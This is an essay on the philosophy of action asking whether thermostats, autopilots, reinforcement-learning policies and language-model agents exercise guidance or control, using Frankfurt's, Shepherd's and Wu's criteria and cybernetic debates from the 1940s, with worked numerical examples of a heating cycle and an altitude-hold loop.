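# Whether reinforcement-learning policies and language-model agents exercise guidance or control

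## What philosophers mean by guidance, control and selection

The philosophy of action studies the difference between doing something and having something happen to one. Someone who raises a hand to greet a friend does something, but someone whose hand rises because a magnetic pulse has stimulated the brain does not, even if the two movements would look the same on film. For most of its history the field dealt with healthy adult humans. It later took in infants and animals, and more recently machines. Reinforcement learning, a way of training software by trial and reward, has produced programs that play games and move robot hands, and companies now sell language models that write code, run it and try again when it fails. People often describe such systems with verbs of action. This does little to show that the systems act, because, as Wong points out in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025),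 people also say that detergent cleans stains and volcanoes destroy villages.

Some philosophers hold that a system acts when it guides or controls what it does, whether or not it is conscious. If they are right, we don't need to know whether a trained program is conscious to decide whether it acts. But philosophers use "guide" and "control" in several senses, and a system can guide or control its behavior in one sense but not another.

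In *The problem of action* (1978, reprinted 1988), Harry Frankfurt describes the central problem as explaining the contrast between what an agent does and what merely happens to him. He opposed the approach that looks for this difference in the causes of the movement. Donald Davidson gave the classic version of that approach in 1963. On Davidson's view, a person flips a switch intentionally only if a suitable pair of mental states caused her to flip it, such as a wish to have the room lit and a belief that flipping the switch would light it.

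A well-known case is a problem for the causal approach. A climber holding a companion on a rope forms the intention to let go. The intention horrifies him so much that he trembles, and the rope slips through his fingers. The right sort of mental state caused the right sort of movement, but the climber did not perform the action of letting go. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, argues that such cases trouble us because the climber lacks control, and that people's intuitions about action therefore contain a control condition. He admits that this is not proof, since a theory might explain the intuition in another way, and defenders of the causal approach have proposed many repairs. Still, this case explains why several philosophers turned from what comes before a movement to how the agent relates to the movement while it is happening.

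Wong distinguishes the problem of action, which is when a stretch of behaviour is an exercise of a system's agency, from the problem of agenthood, which is whether the system can act at all. The problem of agenthood is prior, because if a system cannot act, none of its behaviour is action. Philosophers have mostly passed over it because nobody doubted that healthy adults are agents. Computer scientists pass over it by definition. The standard textbook of artificial intelligence, by Russell and Norvig, describes the field as the study of agents that "receive percepts from the environment and perform actions", where each agent implements a function from sequences of percepts to actions. Many programs fit this description, but it remains open whether any of them acts in the sense that interested Frankfurt.

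One can easily draw some line between active and passive in a machine. For example, an output that a program produces through learning looks more like the program's own doing than one caused by a glitch in a circuit. Wong, who gives this example, adds that the contrast does not yet show that the learned output is active in any substantial way. One also cannot settle whether a system is an agent before considering action, because answering that question requires some idea of what it would be for the system's main kinds of behaviour to be actions.

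Researchers usually look for evidence of agency in one of two ways. Some study creatures that plainly act, identify the internal organisation that makes this possible, and look for it elsewhere. Others watch a system's behaviour and ask whether they can make sense of it without treating the system as an agent. Wong finds a weakness in each approach. The architectural approach can exclude a machine merely because its parts work unlike a nervous system. The behavioural approach attributes agency too freely. Heider and Simmel showed in 1944 that people see agents even in animations of flat geometric shapes. Wong concludes, with good reason, that investigators need both approaches. If a system behaved convincingly but turned out to have nothing inside that could plausibly support agency, observers would stop regarding it as an agent.

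### Feedback towards a goal

The least demanding criterion is feedback. A feedback system has a sensor that measures some quantity, a control system that compares the measurement with a goal value, and an effector that changes things in response. There is feedback towards a goal when the system's output depends on the difference between the goal value and the measured value, and tends to reduce that difference towards zero. A toaster that switches off after two minutes has no such feedback, because the state of the toast doesn't affect when it switches off.

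The human body has many of these loops. *Agentially Controlled Action*, a paper on the difference between what a body regulates and what a person does, describes the one that regulates ordinary breathing when a person isn't attending to it, including during sleep. Chemical receptors in the brainstem and near the large arteries act as the sensor, mostly by tracking carbon dioxide in the blood. The goal state is an adequate supply of oxygen. When the readings move too far from it, respiratory centres in the brainstem adjust the depth and rhythm of the breath, and the diaphragm and the muscles of the abdomen and rib cage carry out the change.

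Engineers and biologists call such a loop "control". Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, accepts this usage. He says that a system has control in this broad sense if one can model its behaviour in terms of goal-states and processes that drive it into states that satisfy them, but adds that such a system may not be an agent. A stronger claim, called cybernetic teleology, goes back to a 1943 paper by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow. On this view, purpose is nothing more than behaviour directed by feedback about the remaining distance from a goal.

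Two features of the criterion matter for machines. First, the origin of g doesn't matter, so a goal value that an engineer typed in counts as much as one that the system arrived at itself. Second, nothing in the system has to represent g as something to bring about. A spring of the right stiffness or a threshold in a circuit is enough, provided that the output varies with the error in the right direction.

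### Guidance

Frankfurt's account of action sets two conditions for purposive behaviour, and people who cite it sometimes mention only the first. The first is that something would adjust the behaviour's course to compensate for forces that would otherwise interfere with it. The second is that this adjustment must come from an independent mechanism, so that whatever explains the interference does not also explain the adjustment. Water that piles up against a boulder in a stream and then runs round it appears to correct its course, but it fails the second condition because gravity and the shape of the stream bed explain both the piling up and the detour.

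The mechanism may never have to intervene. Frankfurt's example, which Di Nucci quotes, is a driver who coasts downhill, satisfied with the car's course and ready to step in. Behaviour is purposive because the mechanism would correct it if it went off course. Frankfurt can therefore deny that an action needs any particular causal history while agreeing that actions, like everything else, have causes.

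Guidance, in Frankfurt's sense, is purposive behaviour whose adjustments are the agent's own and not merely those of a mechanism inside the agent. Purposive behaviour must be guided in this way to count as action. When a person's pupils widen as the light fades and narrow when it returns, a bodily mechanism makes the adjustments, so the person is not guiding them. On Frankfurt's view, a spider walking across a table does guide its movements. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the case, the spider directly controls the movements of its legs, and those movements have a purpose for the spider.

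The lecture slides *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* reconstruct Frankfurt's argument that intentions cannot explain the contrast between actions and mere happenings. The contrast exists in the lives of spiders, and it is the same one that exists in human lives. Spiders have no intentions and do not deliberate, so intentions cannot explain the contrast in their case. Since the contrast is the same, intentions cannot explain it in the human case either. If the argument works, no theory of action may rely on faculties that spiders lack.

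The claim that the two contrasts are the same is the step most open to doubt. Spiders might instead have a simpler kind of agency that resembles the human kind without sharing its nature. The encyclopedia calls the purposeful behaviour of animals a "low-level" type of active doing, which fits either reading. Even so, the argument is a challenge to anyone who would dismiss artificial agency because programs do not reflect on their reasons, since spiders presumably do not either.

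Buehler's *Guidance of Visual Attention* treats explaining what makes the adjustments the agent's own as the hard part of the problem. A jumping spider guides its legs when it walks towards prey, but not when they contract on contact with a toxic substance. A theory of action has to explain what makes the guidance in walking attributable to the whole spider, and the explanation has to cover other species too. Buehler looks for the answer in psychology. A macaque searching a bush for berries moves its visual attention from place to place, but a bright object that suddenly appears at the edge of its view will capture its attention regardless. According to Buehler, the search differs from this capture because it involves central executive control, a system that draws on several senses and capacities, switches between tasks, keeps relevant information active and suppresses distractions.

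For creatures other than primates, he only conjectures that guidance involves control by a central structure, which need not be psychological, that integrates and coordinates the individual's subsystems. Tyler Burge similarly proposes that action in certain single-celled organisms is coordinated behaviour that comes from the central capacities of the whole organism. Both ideas suggest looking at whether the part that makes the correction brings together information and activity from across the system or works by itself, as the pupil reflex does. Neither provides a test that could be run on a machine today.

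*Agentially Controlled Action* raises a different objection, to the claim that being ready to correct a movement is enough to make it an action. People can take over their breathing whenever they like, for example by holding a breath, deepening it, or sighing to show impatience. If the capacity to intervene made a movement an action, unattended breathing would be an action, and so would every routine blink and swallow. Intuitively, these are things the body does for a person. The paper concludes that agents control a movement only when they actually intervene in it. It adds that research on movement finds small interventions nearly all the time, so this requirement would exclude few real actions.

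A defender of Frankfurt might answer that the brainstem's readiness keeps unattended breathing on course, while the person only has the power to override it. This answer is only partly successful, because someone who is out of breath after a run feels it and deliberately breathes harder, so the person's readiness also helps keep up the oxygen supply. The disagreement affects what counts as evidence, because Frankfurt's account requires knowing what a system would have corrected, while the critics' view also requires a record of corrections it made.

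Di Nucci wants to build a theory of action on guidance. He acknowledges that guidance can fully account for agency only if it is sufficient for agency as well as necessary, and he leaves the full theory for another occasion.

John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's term "guidance control" means something different from Frankfurt's "guidance". It is a condition that people must meet to be morally responsible for what they do, and it depends on how the mechanism behind an action responds to reasons. A spider could therefore guide its legs in Frankfurt's sense without having guidance control in theirs.

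### Control and its degrees

On Shepherd's account, an agent with control can repeatedly bring its behaviour into line with a plan, even as circumstances vary. He imagines a very bad baseball player, Frankie, who shuts his eyes, intends to hit a home run, swings and hits one. The result matches his intention, and the intention helped to cause it, but we would not say that Frankie has much control over hitting home runs. If the pitch had been a little faster or an inch higher, he would probably have missed.

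The plan has to exist somewhere in the agent. Shepherd calls an internal state a plan-state if it represents a goal or a way of behaving and helps to cause the behaviour it represents. The state has to move the agent towards the goal at least partly because its content sets out a way to get there. It must also belong to the agent, as an intention does. The states of a person's early visual system belong to a part of the person, and although the processing there is plausibly controlled, the person does not exercise that control. Intentions are the obvious plan-states, but Shepherd leaves room for desires, urges and perhaps certain perceptual states. This lets him avoid the argument from spiders, so long as something in the spider represents where it is going.

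Shepherd borrows his account of the structure of plans from Myles Brand, who in 1986 modelled a plan as an ordered triple ⟨A, h, g⟩. A is a set of types of behaviour, h orders them by which depends on which, and g specifies which results are the actual goals. The model needs g because two people may bake from the same recipe, with the same A and h, while one wants a cake and the other wants to test the recipe. If the cake turns out badly, the first has failed, but the second has found out what she wanted to know. A plan can be as simple as a single step, such as "move left", and need not take the form of sentences. Philosophers have suggested that maps, mental images and representations of magnitude can all serve in practical reasoning, and Shepherd treats the format of plans as an empirical question.

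With plan-states in place he can define how much control an agent has. Take a plan-state P, a level L at which behaviour matches the content of P, and a set C of circumstances. Then:

degree of control = (number of circumstances in C where the agent reaches L or better) ÷ (number of circumstances in C)

The definition requires that C be well selected and that P play a causal role in the agent's behaviour in every member of C.

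Shepherd gives the example of Bill, who throws a dart in each of 100 circumstances, intending each time to hit the bullseye. He hits it 11 times, so his degree of control at the level of a perfect match is 0.11. He lands the dart within one inch of the bullseye 46 times and within five inches 82 times, so his degrees of control at those looser levels are 0.46 and 0.82. Bill's degree of control therefore depends on how close to the bullseye counts as close enough.

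Judging a player's control also requires specifying the circumstances in which he throws. A set of circumstances is well selected, roughly, if whoever chose it has stated which factors stay fixed, which vary and by how much, and if it is large enough that adding more cases would not substantially change the result. We can learn nothing useful about Frankie from one home run and one miss. Shepherd also compares Bill, now a professional, with a recreational player called Torrey. Bill has more ways to go about hitting a triple-twenty, and subtler ones, so their plans will differ, and a fair comparison fixes only the goal. An amateur may do well in his own pub with his own darts and much worse in a strange one, while the professional does well nearly everywhere. The amateur's high score is real, but he can achieve it only in a narrow set of circumstances.

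Shepherd resists averaging an agent's control across different sets of circumstances into a single number. An agent's degree of control over reaching some goal might be 0.8 across one set, 0.7 across another and 0.26 across a third, and merging the sets could hide the fatigue or distraction that explains the low figure. He thinks of the control an agent possesses as something like a histogram with many dimensions, so there will sometimes be no clear answer to which of two agents has more control.

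Without the proviso about the plan-state, a boulder pushed off a hilltop would have perfect control, because it reaches the bottom every time, even though nothing in it represents the bottom. The proviso is also the hardest part of the definition to check. Anyone with a tape measure can score Bill's throws, but showing that a plan-state helped to produce them takes evidence about what goes on inside Bill. One can usually get that evidence from a person by asking. A high success rate isn't enough to show that a program has control. Someone also has to find a state in the program that represents the goal or the way of behaving, and show that the behaviour depends on it.

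Possessing control differs from exercising it on a particular occasion. Alfred Mele describes a philosopher who intends to knock over a glass as a distraction, but the intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes and knocks the glass over. His behaviour matches his plan, but he does not exercise control in producing it. Defining the exercise of control as a plan causing behaviour "in a controlled way" would be circular. Shepherd tries to avoid this by first defining possession of control through success rates. An agent that possesses control then exercises it, roughly, when it carries out a plan in its normal way. On this account, the philosopher does not exercise control because he does not normally carry out such plans through a shaking hand.

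A person can therefore control an outcome without guiding everything that leads to it. Bill guides his throw of a dart but not its flight, because nobody can correct a dart in the air. Where the dart lands can still be under his control to degree 0.46, since he can put it within an inch of the bullseye 46% of the time. Philosophers also disagree about what control requires inside the agent. Di Nucci argues that an account of control need not cite mental states as causes, though he does not deny that people have intentions or that intentions play some causal role. For Shepherd, control requires a plan-state for the behaviour to match. A machine that reliably corrects itself but has no discoverable plan-state would be a clear case of control for Di Nucci and a doubtful one for Shepherd.

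### Selection for action

Wayne Wu's account of action starts with selection, which comes before there is any behaviour to correct. A person at a table sees a cup, a pen and a telephone. She could reach for, push away or point at any of them, which gives nine possible pairings of object and response, and real situations have far more. Wu calls this the Many-Many Problem, because many inputs and many outputs are possible and no behaviour occurs until one input informs one output. On his view, to act is to solve this problem through selection for action, which means settling on one response to one input when several of each are available.

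The view explains why reflexes are not actions. When a doctor taps the tendon below the knee, one stimulus produces one response, so there is no problem to solve. The view also ties action to attention, because Wu counts selecting the cup to guide the hand as a way of attending to it. In deliberate human action, an intention largely settles which object and which response are selected. Someone who intends to drink is already biased towards the cup and towards grasping it.

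The basic idea of selection involves neither correction nor success rates. A person who picks one target out of several and throws a dart at it has selected, even if she shuts her eyes as the dart leaves her hand and is a terrible shot. Shepherd discusses Wu's view of control as an alternative to his own, and the two views conflict. Frankie, batting with his eyes shut, could have held off or bunted, so he made a selection, but he lacked the ability to make it succeed.

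The weakness of the view, at least in its bare form, is that many things count as selection even though no agent guides them. A vending machine has several buttons and several drinks, and each press leads to one drink. One can reply that the machine has nothing to settle, since each button fixes its drink and the customer chose the button. Captured attention is harder to dismiss. When the bright object draws the macaque's eye away from the berries, Buehler says, separate systems assign priorities to locations on a kind of map of the scene, and attention goes to the location with the highest priority. That is a selection among several candidates, but the monkey did not guide it. So the view needs an account of what makes a selection the agent's, much as Frankfurt needs one for corrections. Wu's appeal to intention supplies one for people, but the question remains open for systems without clear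 intentions.

### Policies, rewards and harnesses

Applying these criteria to artificial systems requires some terms from machine learning. A policy is the function that turns a system's inputs into its outputs, often written π(a | s), the probability of action a given input s. It closely resembles the function from percepts to actions in Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many numbers called weights.

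In reinforcement learning the designers also specify a reward, a number that scores how things are going: points in a game, for instance, or one for a solved puzzle and zero otherwise. The optimizer is the training algorithm that changes the weights to raise the reward. In the simplest version the system tries something, the optimizer estimates which small change in the weights would have made high-reward behaviour more likely, and it makes that change. If θ stands for the weights, J(θ) for the expected total reward and α for a small step size, the update is

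θ ← θ + α∇J(θ)

where ∇J(θ) is the direction in which the expected reward rises fastest. Training repeats this a very large number of times.

When training ends, the policy's weights are fixed and the optimizer plays no further part. Many policies never receive the reward as an input, even during training. The reward goes to the optimizer, and the policy receives only the game screen or sensor readings. Two different processes can therefore look like correction. During training, the optimizer changes the policy after failures. In use, a fixed-weight policy may still respond to a disturbance, because the disturbance changes its inputs and therefore its outputs. It may also carry information from one moment to the next if its network has a memory. "The system learned to correct its mistakes" can describe either process, and the difference matters considerably for Frankfurt's question about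 who makes the correction.

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. According to Wong, a chatbot such as ChatGPT is usually trained first to predict text, then further on examples and by reinforcement learning from human feedback. On its own, such a model only produces text. A language-model agent is a language model that calls tools and reads their results in a loop run by ordinary software, called the harness. When the model's output contains a request to run a program, the harness runs it, adds the result to the record of everything so far, and feeds the record back to the model, which produces its next output.

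The weights typically stay fixed throughout, while the record changes. If the first attempt fails and a later one succeeds, that is error recovery, which means getting back on course after a failed step, whatever prompted the correction. Error recovery does not by itself show guidance, because the correction may have been prompted by the model's own reading of an error message, by a harness that automatically retries failed commands, or by a user who typed that the answer was wrong.

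### What to ask of each system

The criteria and the machine-learning terms together give a set of questions that apply to a thermostat as well as to a coding agent:

1. Does feedback about the remaining distance from a goal direct the behaviour, and what measures that distance?
2. If something interfered with the behaviour, would an independent mechanism correct it? Has anyone interfered in order to find out?
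3. What makes the correction: the system as a whole, a single mechanism inside it, or something outside it, such as an optimizer, a harness or a person?
4. Does the system contain a plan-state, and what evidence shows that this state helps to cause the behaviour?
5. How often does the system reach a stated match with its plan, how close a match is that, and across which circumstances?
6. Are several inputs and several responses available to it, and what settles it on one pairing?
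7. Which goal does the evidence support, and would some other goal fit the same behaviour equally well?

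## The thermostat, and whether feedback is enough for purpose

A heating thermostat is simple enough that nobody disputes how it works, so any disagreement among philosophers about whether it has a purpose must come from their theories. Devices of this kind are old. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of feedback control, quotes a 1624 description of a furnace by Cornelis Drebbel that would hold a fire at any desired heat.

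### One cycle of the heating

Suppose someone sets the dial to 20°C. The thermostat compares the measured temperature, T, with two thresholds on either side of this set-point:

- if T ≤ 19.5°C, it switches the boiler on;
- if T ≥ 20.5°C, it switches the boiler off;
- in between, it leaves the boiler as it was.

The gap between the thresholds stops the boiler from switching on and off every few seconds. Suppose the room loses 0.05°C a minute when the boiler is off and gains 0.10°C a minute when it is on. The room takes 20 minutes to cool from 20.5°C to 19.5°C and 10 minutes to warm up again, so the boiler runs for 10 minutes in every 30.

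Now someone opens a window just as the cooling room passes 20°C, which cools the room by a further 0.05°C a minute. The room reaches 19.5°C in 5 minutes instead of 10. The boiler comes on, but the room now gains only 0.05°C a minute, so it takes 20 minutes to reach 20.5°C. In each later cycle, the boiler is off for 10 minutes and on for 20. It runs twice as much as before, and the room stays between the same two temperatures.

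The thermostat detects only the temperature at its sensor, not the window, and would respond in the same way to a block of ice on the shelf beside it. Its ability to compensate is also limited. If the window cooled the room by 0.20°C a minute, the room would still cool by 0.10°C a minute with the boiler running constantly.

### The 1943 definition

The classic argument that this counts as purpose comes from the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow, in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces their paper to wartime work on a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The three men proposed to study objects by relating what goes into them to what comes out, leaving aside their inner structure.

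They define behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings. Behaviour is active if the thing itself supplies the energy for its output. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where a goal is a final condition in which the thing reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. They call purposeful behaviour teleological when negative feedback controls it, so that the remaining error determines the correction.

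They thought that only some machines are purposeful. Designers make a roulette wheel so that it has no purpose. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands do not move towards any final condition. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful because reaching a goal is part of how it works. They also allowed for purpose without feedback during the act, as when a snake strikes at a frog too quickly to correct the movement by sight.

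Rosenblueth and his co-authors don't discuss thermostats, and to apply their scheme to one we have to decide where the device ends. A wall thermostat burns no fuel and controls energy that stays outside it, which they class as passive behaviour, along with the soaring of a bird. If we count the boiler as part of the system, its behaviour becomes active, purposeful and teleological. It still isn't predictive, because the thermostat responds only to the current temperature it measures, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse is going to be.

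The definition of a goal also fits the thermostat less well than the torpedo. The torpedo can receive signals from the ship it is meant to hit, but the thermostat senses only the room's current temperature and can't receive signals from a room at 20°C that doesn't exist yet. Critics later developed this point into the goal-failure objection, which holds that feedback cannot explain aiming at something absent or impossible.

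### Taylor's objection and the reply

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, argued that the 1943 paper's definitions admit too much. He noted that a perfectly static object surrounded by moving ones would exhibit "behavior". A lamp post beside a busy road, for example, would be behaving. This is correct but a weak objection, since the 1943 paper already concedes that behaviour alone is too broad a notion to be useful. A lamp post also supplies no energy, so its behaviour isn't active.

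His better example concerns purpose itself. A ship pulls a torpedo by a rope tied to the torpedo's nose. The torpedo will end up hitting the ship, and if something knocks it off course, the rope will pull it back. By the cybernetic definition, it seems to be a teleological machine. One can reply that the torpedo's behaviour is passive because the ship supplies the energy, but that reply no longer works if the torpedo has its own motor and the rope only steers it. A defender of the definition then has to say that real feedback requires a signal about the error, and that a rope only delivers a pull. That distinction is reasonable, but it depends on how the correction works, which the 1943 method was supposed to leave out.

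Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They complained that Taylor objected to almost everything in their paper, and they dismissed some of his points as merely verbal. They also offered a challenge, which *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes. A car follows a man along a road to run him down. Would we analyse the car's behaviour very differently if mechanical sensors and controls were guiding it instead of a human driver?

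Whether the car has a driver probably makes no difference to the man on the road, since he has to jump out of the way in either case. But when there is a driver, we say that the driver means to kill him, not that the car does. So even if a driverless car behaves in the same way, its behaviour doesn't show that it has a purpose of its own.

In a rejoinder, also from 1950, Taylor gave his own account of purpose, which tied it to desire and belief. He used "belief" broadly enough to cover a man who sits on a chair without wondering whether it will hold him. He also doubted that anyone could identify an inanimate thing's goal without tacitly appealing to human purposes, an early form of the goal-indeterminacy objection.

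According to the rejoinder, the cybernetic thesis was not new either. Ralph Barton Perry had reviewed a nearly identical one in 1917, including examples of thermostats and steam-engine governors. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, Perry provisionally defined purpose as the determination of an action by its agreement with the agent's expectation. A thermostat fits both definitions poorly, because nothing in it represents what the boiler will do to the room.

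### Persistence, plasticity and fields

Later writers looked for a way to grade goal-directedness without appealing to beliefs. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea follow the philosopher Ernest Nagel in naming two marks of it: persistence, the tendency to return to a path after a disturbance, and plasticity, the tendency to find that path from many starting points.

The thermostat shows persistence when the window opens, as long as the boiler can supply enough heat. Its plasticity is greater when the room starts too cold than when it starts too hot. If the family comes home to a house at 5°C, the boiler can bring it to 20.5°C in 155 minutes at the rate given above. If they come home to 28°C in a heatwave, the thermostat can only leave the boiler off, and the room may stay hot for days. A system that could also cool the room would have more plasticity.

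But these two marks are easy to meet. A ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push, from any point on the side. Babcock and McShea accept this kind of result, and count even a rock falling down a well as minimally goal-directed. Frankfurt's account of purposive behaviour is stricter, because it requires an independent mechanism that corrects the behaviour. The thermostat has one, but the ball does not, and neither does water running round a boulder. The open window explains why the room cooled, but to explain why the boiler came on, one has to mention the sensor and the switch.

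Babcock and McShea's own theory is that a larger field around a goal-directed thing steers it. Their main example is a dung beetle, which rolls its ball away from the dung pile in a straight line using the pattern of polarized light in the sky. When researchers blocked the beetles' view of the sky with shields, the beetles could no longer find their way. The beetle needs the machinery in its brain, but the information about which way to go comes only from the sky.

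The theory applies to the thermostat if we treat the air in the room as the field. If someone seals the sensor in an insulated box, the thermostat stops responding to the room's temperature, much as the shielded beetle loses its direction. The match isn't perfect, because the air doesn't determine which temperature the room should have. If someone turns the dial from 20°C to 17°C, air at 18°C switches the boiler off instead of on. Babcock and McShea can answer that the dial belongs to the internal machinery, which they admit is needed. Still, a good part of what we would call the goal is then in the machinery rather than the field.

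They hold that agents are only a subset of goal-directed systems. An agent contains some of the fields that steer it, and these direct its smaller parts. A swimmer carried out to sea by a current is goal-directed but is not the agent of that movement, whereas one who swims out to escape noisy children is directed by her own wants. Agency comes in degrees, and systems with more layers of internal direction generally have more of it. They grant even a hurricane a little agency, because its rotating winds direct the eye that forms within them. A thermostat has a sensor that moves a switch, so it probably belongs near the bottom of the scale, above a rock and well below a bacterium.

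Babcock and McShea say that the shielded beetle has more agency than the one that can see the sky, because more of what determines its movement is inside it. This is a strange consequence, though they regard it as a virtue of their theory. It means that they use "control" differently from Shepherd. For them, A controls B if changes in A reliably show up in B. But a beetle that wanders aimlessly has lost control, in Shepherd's sense, over getting away from the pile, since it now seldom succeeds.

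### A verdict from each criterion

The thermostat satisfies cybernetic teleology, and its behaviour is purposive by Frankfurt's two conditions, but that behaviour is better described as unguided. A thermostat, unlike a person with a pupil reflex, is nothing more than its mechanism, so one could argue that the whole system makes its own corrections. Buehler's conjecture about a central coordinating structure counts against this argument, because a thermostat has no set of subsystems to coordinate.

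The best candidate for a plan-state is the set-point. It passes part of the test, because turning the dial makes the room settle at a different temperature, which shows that the setting helps to cause the result. It is less clear that the setting represents anything. In an old mechanical thermostat, it is the position of a piece of metal. A digital one stores a number and compares it with the reading, which looks more like a representation. But the number specifies only a result, while Shepherd also requires a way to reach it, which in a thermostat is in the wiring. We can still count how often the room is within half a degree of the set-point, but without a plan-state the count measures the heating's reliability, not an agent's degree of control.

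The thermostat most clearly fails the criterion of selection for action. It has two responses, on and off, but only one kind of input. The reading and the boiler's present state together always determine the response, so there is nothing left to select.

### Whether a thermostat has beliefs

In *True Believers* (1981), Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that has them. We can predict a thermostat's behaviour this way. It "believes" that the room is too cold and "wants" it warmer, so it turns on the boiler.

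Dennett recognized that little about a thermostat's inner states ties them to heat in particular, since the same device with a different sensor and output could regulate the water in a tank. If we gave it more ways to get information about the temperature and more ways to affect it, its states would fit fewer and fewer other situations. Dennett saw no point along the way at which real belief suddenly begins, which is why he allowed the simple thermostat a minimal version of the beliefs people have.

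John Searle gave the best-known reply in 1980, when he responded to a similar claim by the computer scientist John McCarthy. Searle argued that a theory of mind has to explain what people have and thermostats lack, so a theory that gives beliefs to thermostats fails. Someone who thinks that belief comes in degrees will not accept the premise.

Dennett's own work suggests a less question-begging objection. He says that we could treat a lectern as a rational agent that wants to stay where it is, but that this would predict nothing we didn't already know. The same is nearly true of the thermostat. Anyone who knows its two thresholds can predict everything it will do, so ascribing beliefs to it adds only convenience. The case for ascribing beliefs is stronger when a system, unlike a thermostat, is too complicated to predict from its rules.

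### Where recent AI taxonomies place it

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) excludes the thermostat from "functional agency", which it defines by three conditions. The system must generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. The paper rates the thermostat as "reactive" on the first condition and "none" on the other two, because its designers left the physics of heating implicit. It grants a language model some degree of all three.

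A thermostat uses feedback to correct the temperature, but never to correct the rule that links temperature to action. Suppose an installer connects it by mistake to an air conditioner, so that "on" now cools the room. At 19.5°C it switches on, the room gets colder, and it stays on. A system that could adapt would detect that its action now has the opposite effect and reverse the action, but the thermostat keeps making the error worse.

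Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, sets a stricter standard that requires perception, intent, constraint, feedback and a capacity to weigh what matters in the situation. He holds that a system that entirely lacks any one of these is not an agent, which excludes the thermostat because it cannot weigh what matters. Ferreira grants that feedback explains how a system regulates its behaviour once it has a target, but he says it does not explain how one of several possible targets becomes the one that matters. A thermostat's user makes that choice by setting the temperature.

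Both taxonomies are proposals for how to use the word "agent" in engineering, and neither refutes the cybernetic view of purpose. They classify devices by design, so two thermostats can fall into different categories. A thermostat that records how long the house takes to warm up, and starts the boiler early enough to reach 20°C by seven in the morning, is predictive in the sense of the 1943 paper. It also has a crude model of its action's effect, and if it updates that model when the boiler ages, it is adaptive.

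## The aircraft autopilot, and whose guidance the flight is under

An autopilot usually operates alongside a pilot who watches it, sets its targets and can switch it off, whereas a thermostat can run for weeks in an empty house. Both the autopilot and the pilot can correct the flight, so it isn't obvious whose guidance the flight is under when only the autopilot is correcting it.

One of an autopilot's simplest jobs is altitude hold, which keeps the aircraft at a chosen height. The crew choose a mode, which determines what the autopilot regulates, and a target. In heading mode, the autopilot steers towards a compass direction the crew have selected. In vertical-speed mode, it keeps the aircraft climbing or descending at a set rate. The mode therefore determines what counts as an error. An aircraft 60 feet too low for altitude hold may be exactly on target in vertical-speed mode.

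In altitude-hold mode, sensors measure the pressure of the surrounding air, which falls with height, and a computer converts the reading into an altitude. The computer subtracts this altitude from the target to get the error, which it turns into a command to move the elevators, hinged surfaces on the tail that raise or lower the nose. The autopilot holds air pressure constant rather than height, so if the aircraft flies into a region of lower pressure, the autopilot takes it slightly lower to keep the same reading.

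### One gust through the loop

Suppose the target is 35,000 feet and the computer follows a simple rule, where e is the error in feet:

climb rate in feet per minute = 6e

A downward gust leaves the aircraft at 34,940 feet. The error is 60 feet, so the computer commands a climb of 360 feet per minute, or 6 feet per second. The table shows what happens next if the aircraft adopts each commanded rate immediately and the computer recalculates every five seconds.

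| Seconds after the gust | Error | Commanded climb |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 ft | 360 ft/min |
| 5 | 30 ft | 180 ft/min |
| 10 | 15 ft | 90 ft/min |
| 15 | 7.5 ft | 45 ft/min |

Each step halves the error. A real autopilot recalculates many times a second, so the climb tapers off smoothly. The autopilot can also vary the size of its correction, whereas a thermostat can only turn the boiler on or off.

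The simple rule fails in air that keeps sinking. If the air sinks at 300 feet per minute, the aircraft settles 50 feet too low, because at that error the commanded climb only cancels the sinking. Engineers solve this by adding a second term, which sums the error over time:

climb rate = 6e + k∫e dt

The sum grows while the aircraft is too low, and the command grows with it until the aircraft is back at 35,000 feet. The correction now depends on past errors as well as the present one.

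### Frankfurt's two questions

According to Aguilar (2020), in *The Standard Story of Action and the Problem of Agential Guidance*, Frankfurt set philosophers the tasks of explaining what guided behaviour is and when the guidance belongs to the agent, not just to some local process in the agent's body.

The first task is easy here, because the flight is purposive behaviour. The gust explains why the aircraft sank, but not why the elevators moved. Explaining that requires the sensor, the target and the computer, which together make up an independent mechanism. If a gust tips up the nose of an aeroplane without an autopilot, the air striking the tail also tends to push the nose down again. But the same airflow explains both the disturbance and the recovery, as with water running round a boulder, and it won't return the aeroplane to 35,000 feet.

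The second task is harder, because the corrections might be guided by the autopilot, guided by the pilot, or merely produced by a mechanism, as when a pupil adjusts to light. The complexity of the corrections doesn't settle which it is. Aguilar mentions anarchic hand syndrome, in which a person's hand seems to guide complex actions that the person does not own. If a hand can do this without the person guiding it, an autopilot can make skilled corrections without anyone guiding them.

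It also doesn't matter that the aircraft isn't part of the pilot's body. Frankfurt's best-known example of guidance is about a car.

### The downhill driver and the monitoring pilot

According to Frankfurt, a car coasting downhill is under its driver's guidance even if she is satisfied with its course and never touches the wheel or the brake. In the passage Di Nucci quotes, Frankfurt requires that the driver was prepared to intervene if necessary and was in a position to do so "more or less effectively".

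A pilot who monitors an autopilot seems to be in the same position. She is satisfied with the altitude, watches the instruments and can take over at any moment. By Frankfurt's standard, the flight is under her guidance even if she doesn't touch the controls for hours. A passenger may be just as satisfied with the altitude, but he can't change it.

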